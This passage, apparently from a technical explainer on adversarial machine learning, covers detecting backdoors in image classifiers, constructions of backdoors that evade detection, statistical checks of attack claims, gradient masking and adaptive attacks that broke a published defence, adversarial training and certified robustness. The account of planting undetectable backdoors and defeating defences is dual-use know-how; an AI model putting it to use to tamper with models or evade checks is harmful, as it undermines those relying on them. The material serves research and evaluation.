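To check that the method did not depend on their own expertise, Sun and colleagues recruited 15 people with a basic knowledge of machine learning. The five who used the method were right 89 per cent of the time about whether a classifier had a backdoor. Their triggers worked on 97 per cent of images when the classifier had a backdoor and 6 per cent when it was clean.

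The 6 per cent is consistent with the natural triggers found by Tao and colleagues, because cropping a visible patch is a much weaker search than optimising hundreds of pixels against the classifier. That weakness may make cropping the better test for tampering, since it finds planted shortcuts and misses most natural ones. But a recovered pattern that works may not be the attacker's trigger, and a filter that blocks only that pattern may leave others usable.

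### Ordinary attacks that end in the target class

If a backdoor is a shortcut to its target class, untargeted attacks should often end in that class. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, computed untargeted adversarial examples for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A backdoored classifier assigned more than 40 per cent of them to the backdoor's target class, while on a clean classifier they were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The pattern held for every target class they tried and for several kinds of trigger, including warping.

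The resemblance extends to the network's internal values. The backdoored classifier's adversarial examples had features closer to those of images with the trigger than to those of a clean classifier's adversarial examples. Niu and colleagues suspect that the backdoored classifier's adversarial examples activate the same units as the trigger. The results for SmoothInv fit this explanation. When the planted trigger had nine pixels, a gradient search on one image, even without added noise, produced a pattern that worked on 84 per cent of other images.

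Niu and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier. They conclude that the adversarial change is very similar to the trigger, but their proof never guarantees a cosine similarity above 0.38, however strong the trigger. A similarity of 0.38 is still far above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

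Counting how often untargeted attacks end in each class is an easy additional check, but it is not conclusive, because universal patterns can also push most images into a few classes on clean networks.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Sun and colleagues conclude that a backdoor in a poisoned classifier is never secret, but their evidence comes from patches planted by standard methods. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor better than this in some networks. In their construction, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the tampered network from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

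The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units whose weights are random. In a clean network, the weights come from a distribution that varies equally in all directions. In the tampered one, they vary slightly more along one secret direction, and moving an input along that direction activates the backdoor. Detecting the extra variation is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in the relevant range. The guarantee depends on that belief. It is also weaker than cryptographers usually demand, because a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks too slowly, as the network grows, to count as negligible.

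In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both trained on images in the usual way. They choose a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, rather than a random secret one, and strengthen the network's response along it. They report high success rates with almost no loss of accuracy. None of the five defences they tried, including Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, removed the backdoor without making the classifier unusable.

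The earlier proof does not extend to these networks because it requires independent random weights, and training makes weights depend on one another. Eggen and colleagues show that detection amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, and they conjecture that this is intractable in practice. They also assume that the examiner has no clean version of the network to compare it with. The failure of five defences is consistent with the conjecture, but another defence might succeed.

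A preprint by Choudhary and colleagues offers a proof for image classifiers that are already trained. According to Eggen and colleagues, however, the proof compares the tampered network with a copy of the original that has random noise added. An examiner would normally expect a comparison with the original itself.

Eggen and colleagues also make the distinction between planted and found triggers less clear. They argue that every trained network contains directions an attacker could exploit, so the attacker need only identify one. Their trigger, like a found trigger, comes from a search. Its success rate therefore measures the effect of tampering only when compared with the rate the same search achieves on the untouched network.

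Even if a backdoor is undetectable, outsiders may still be able to control the classifier. An efficient trigger search could serve as a detector, so it would have to give much the same results on a classifier with an undetectable backdoor as on a clean one. Those results could still include small triggers that work, as they did in the clean classifiers Tao and colleagues examined. In that case, only records of the classifier's training and handling could show whether anyone had tampered with it.

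## Checking a claimed success or a claimed resistance

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack makes it give wrong outputs for 36 of those 90. The success rate is 36/90, or 40 per cent, because only the images the classifier originally got right were eligible. The accuracy that remains is

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

which here gives 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Someone who divides by all 100 images would report a success rate of 36 per cent. Someone who counts every wrong output would report 46 per cent, including the ten mistakes the classifier made before the attack. A reader therefore can't compare two success rates without knowing the denominator of each.

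The success rate of a targeted attack should exclude images that the classifier already puts in the target class. Suppose the classifier spreads 1,000 images evenly over ten classes, and adding a shared pattern puts 550 of them in the target class. If 100 of those were there from the start, the pattern moved 450 of the other 900, so its success rate is 50 per cent, not 55. If images already in the target class were counted, a pattern that does nothing would score 10 per cent, or 50 per cent with only two classes.

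The count also has to use new images, meaning ones that were not used to search for the pattern or to choose among finished patterns. If someone tests 20 patterns on 100 images each, and every pattern truly works half the time, the best will typically score about 59 per cent. Measuring the chosen pattern on a new set of images removes this bias.

### How many trials

An attack that fails on all 100 images may still have a true success rate of about 3 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.0295. In general, n trials without a success rule out rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so showing that a rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

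Each trial has to use a different image, because 100 attempts on one image reveal almost nothing about the others. The limit also applies only to the attack used, because a better search might succeed on every image.

Rates in the middle of the range are less certain. With 40 successes in 100 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 50 per cent. Comparing two attacks on the same images helps, because the images on which both succeed or both fail cancel out. If one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images and another on 40, a difference that large could easily arise by chance between separate samples. But suppose the images are the same, and both attacks succeed on 38 of them, only the first on 12 and only the second on 2. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1 time in 80. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses this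 method, McNemar's test, to compare attacks that change only a few pixels.

### Controls

A random pattern of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the image at all. But random noise may look quite different from an optimised pattern, so a stricter control is to turn the optimised pattern upside down. Flipping keeps its norm, contrast and texture but breaks its match with the image. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimised patterns on ten networks and tested them on two others. The patterns succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, but changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of predictions when flipped.

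The control for an input program is a blank program with an equally capable label mapping, and the control for a suspected backdoor is the same trigger search run on clean classifiers.

Someone also has to check that the finished change is within the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an early version of their results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because the final changes were ten times larger than the budget allowed. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Stanislav Fort, who had helped to design the defence, found the error. The corrected procedure saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program then tests them against the original images and the original defence.

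### Checking that the true class has not changed

Most researchers assume that small changes to an image do not change its true class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this the proximity assumption. When it is false, the classifier's new output may be correct. Showing the altered images to people tests the assumption directly.

The design of that check affects the result. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a button for each of the ten classes and a "Cannot tell" button. Without that last option, a lucky guess would look like recognition. The test mixes the attacked images with unaltered images and images with ordinary random noise, and participants do not know which kind they are looking at.

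*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's apparent agreement with a network about strange optimised images was weak and varied from person to person. Some of it came from educated guesses based on colour and the few answers available. When the experimenters controlled for these factors, agreement fell to nearly chance.

Better-controlled experiments still find that people respond to adversarial changes, though only slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people images for about 65 milliseconds, with pixel values changed by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. They made more mistakes with the adversarial changes than with the same changes flipped. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

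*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used changes of between 2 and 16. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like some other class, such as a cat. One version carried a change meant to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other carried the same change flipped left to right. Participants chose the first version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Since neither picture had to look like a cat, the result shows a faint influence and not a change of class.

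*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small image changes optimised against robust networks can strongly alter the category people see, while those optimised against ordinary networks do not. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this affects a standard test. The researchers attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network on all 10,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, then classified those 2,629. The researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

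The proximity assumption is therefore reasonable for small changes to an ordinary classifier's input, but much less safe for robust classifiers, because a successful attack on one may have to add real features of another class to the image.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A claim of resistance is harder to check than a claim of success, because one working input proves success but no number of failed attacks proves resistance. True robustness is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have no successful change within the budget. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) explains that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on this share, because a failed attack doesn't show whether a successful change exists. A certificate proves that an input has no such change, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound. The two bounds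 are often far apart in practice.

An attack can fail because the defence hides the gradient, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, the three-weight classifier's score for the input (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) was −0.2. If a defender rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1 before classification, a tiny change to this input leaves the score unchanged, because rounding is flat almost everywhere. The input gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to move the input.

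The defence stops the gradient search from working but makes the classifier slightly easier to steer. The old change of 0.06 per value gives (0.26, 0.54, 0.46), which rounds to (0.3, 0.5, 0.5), so the score is now 0.15 and the output is A. A change of just over 0.05 per value is enough, whereas the undefended classifier needed 0.057.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent, then test the change on the complete classifier. This is an adaptive test, one designed for the particular defence. A defence that adds random noise requires a different adaptation, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws.

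Gradients can also vanish without any defence, for example when a network is so confident that its probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in classifiers for voting data. A modified version of Croce and Hein's scaled margin overcame the problem.

Several results suggest that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- **A search without gradients does better than one with them.** Full access should never be a disadvantage. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found this sign in two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF.
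- **A stronger setting keeps lowering the accuracy.** In the same tests, doubling the steps of the main gradient search and adding random restarts made only a marginal difference to most defences, but lowered SODEF's accuracy by about 9 per cent.
- **One large step beats many small ones.** This can also happen when the small steps are simply too small to use up the budget.
- **Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows.** With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance on equally common classes.

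Zhang and colleagues also describe a test of the attack itself. The test replaces the defended classifier's final layer with a new one, trained so that every input has a nearby input with a different output. A sound attack should then always succeed. Ensemble Everything Everywhere evaluated its defence with an attack that succeeded only 60 per cent of the time on this test.

### A standard attack and a defence that survived it

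Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make weak tests less common. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with the scaled margin
- FAB, which looks for a small change that just crosses a boundary, much as DeepFool does
- Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores

An image counts towards accuracy under attack only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Because the settings are fixed, different groups can compare results, and including Square Attack reduces the risk of being misled by hidden gradients. But a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

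Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, exposed this limit. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and passes them all through one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits. A step called CrossMax then subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, and each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. It keeps the third-highest result for each class, so that a few overconfident layers cannot determine the output.

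The defence had also seemed promising because, when its designers optimised a blank image towards "cat", recognisable parts of a cat appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, and the result suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how much accuracy remained as they strengthened the attack.

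| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

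In every row, the final test used the complete defence, including CrossMax. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from leaving CrossMax out of the search, which indicates that CrossMax was hiding the gradient. The noise can make the classifier get an image wrong on one run and right on the next, so Zhang and colleagues also attacked images it had misclassified at first. This randomness also means that the simple identity between accuracy and attack success rate does not hold.

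Eleven correct classifications out of 100 images are compatible with a true accuracy of about 6 to 19 per cent. That is far below 61.8 per cent, so the small sample does not affect the conclusion. The tests did not cover the larger models that the designers had combined with adversarial training, because neither those models nor their training code was public.

The attack used no new components. Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking this kind of defence now mostly takes persistence with known techniques, and that designers should try all of them before claiming resistance.

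*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which asked language models to write attacks on published defences, also shows how much the result depends on the attacker. One defence was 92.3 per cent accurate without an attack. Attacks by GPT-4o, o1 and one version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 left its accuracy above 91 per cent, but attacks by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a version of Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning reduced it to 0.2 per cent or less.

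### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences that lack a proof. It changes the goal of training to

minimise over θ the average of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over permitted changes δ]

For each batch, adversarial training first holds the weights fixed and uses PGD to find changes to the images that raise the loss. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps with a budget of 8/255, and estimate that ten-step attacks make each round of training take nine times as much compute.

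RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers also invite adaptive tests, partly because designers may tune new defences to AutoAttack. They aim to list the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with those of ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category, with a success rate calculated from the identity above.

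| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Success rate (%) | Best ordinary classifier, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 19.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 8.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 40.4 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 21.2 | 91.0 |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, so the two success rates do not show that the tasks are equally hard. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in design. Robust classifiers averaged 7.6 points lower in clean accuracy than ordinary ones of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in 2026, its newest model dated from 2024.

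All four leaders use the same addition to adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a trained network by replacing any internal value close to its usual average with that average. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56 to 62.12 per cent on ImageNet. The step passes no gradient near the average, like the rounding in the three-weight example. Amini and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a small model, but the record figures come from AutoAttack. The gains of 1.6 and 2.6 points are therefore less certain than the robustness the networks already had.

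### How robust classifiers compare with people

Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the network that scored 73.71 per cent. To estimate a human score on the same images, they assumed that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, then added the average number of its mistakes that the three team members corrected. This gave 90.46 per cent. When the 727 images that no longer showed their original class were excluded, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent.

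A perfect score on this benchmark is thus not a sensible goal, but the network still scores well below people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the attack targeted the network and nobody can run a gradient search against human vision. The human score also comes from three colleagues, a small and unrepresentative sample. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the gap by training larger networks on more data would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024.

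*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared ImageNet classifiers with people on images outside any small perturbation budget. The study used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust classifiers confidently placed in different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes.

The four classifiers in the study agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures made to divide them, so none was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. The average had to be 50 per cent, however good the classifiers were, because each picture divided two of them and a person could agree with exactly one.

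Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training controls a network's behaviour close to its training images, but Reznik and colleagues point out that it gives no direct guidance farther away.

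### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that no change within a certain L2 distance will alter an output. It builds a new classifier around a fixed one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the fixed classifier on each copy.
3. Output the class that appears most often.

If the most common class has probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, the output cannot change within an L2 distance of

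R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and the classifier gives 10 per cent of them a class other than the most common one. A small move helps an attacker most if that 10 per cent all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. That boundary is 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so moving the input by 1.28σ puts the centre on the boundary, with half the copies on each side. With any other arrangement, the input has to move at least as far before the most common class can lose its majority.

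More noise does not always give a larger radius. Doubling σ doubles the radius only if p stays the same, and the fixed classifier usually makes more mistakes on noisier images, though training it on noisy images helps.

p is unknown and has to be estimated from samples. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same class, p could be as low as 99.3 per cent at a confidence level of 99.9 per cent, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ = 0.5. The proof therefore has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of error, and classifying one image takes a thousand runs of the network.

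A certificate covers one input and applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network used alone. It shows only that the output is stable. A classifier that gives every image the same class would be certified on every image, so certified accuracy counts an image only if its stable output is also correct. Unlike accuracy under attack, certified accuracy does not depend on the attacker's skill.

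### What one budget says about another

An L2 radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to each value when every value changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, as the usual test allows, produces an L2 distance of 1.74. The certificate covers changes to every value only up to 2.9/255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is 0.4/255.

A patch is even farther outside the guarantee. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, so a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover even one such pixel. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels can move it by up to 87. The certificate therefore has no bearing on whether a patch would succeed.

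The same caution applies to results from AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests robust ImageNet classifiers separately against attacks that may change 20, 50 or 100 pixels by any amount. Its new attack left accuracy 1.8 to 13.9 points lower than the older Sparse-RS did, so these scores also depend on how strong the search is.

Resistance to patches needs its own proof, which can come from limiting how much of the image each part of the decision uses. For example, suppose a classifier takes one vote from each vertical strip of an image 32 pixels wide. The strips are four pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of the 32 strips. If 25 strips vote for "cat" and seven for "dog", the patch can at worst switch eight votes to "dog", which leaves "cat" ahead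 by 17 to 15 wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. The proof doesn't cover a faint change spread over the whole image, which could alter every vote.
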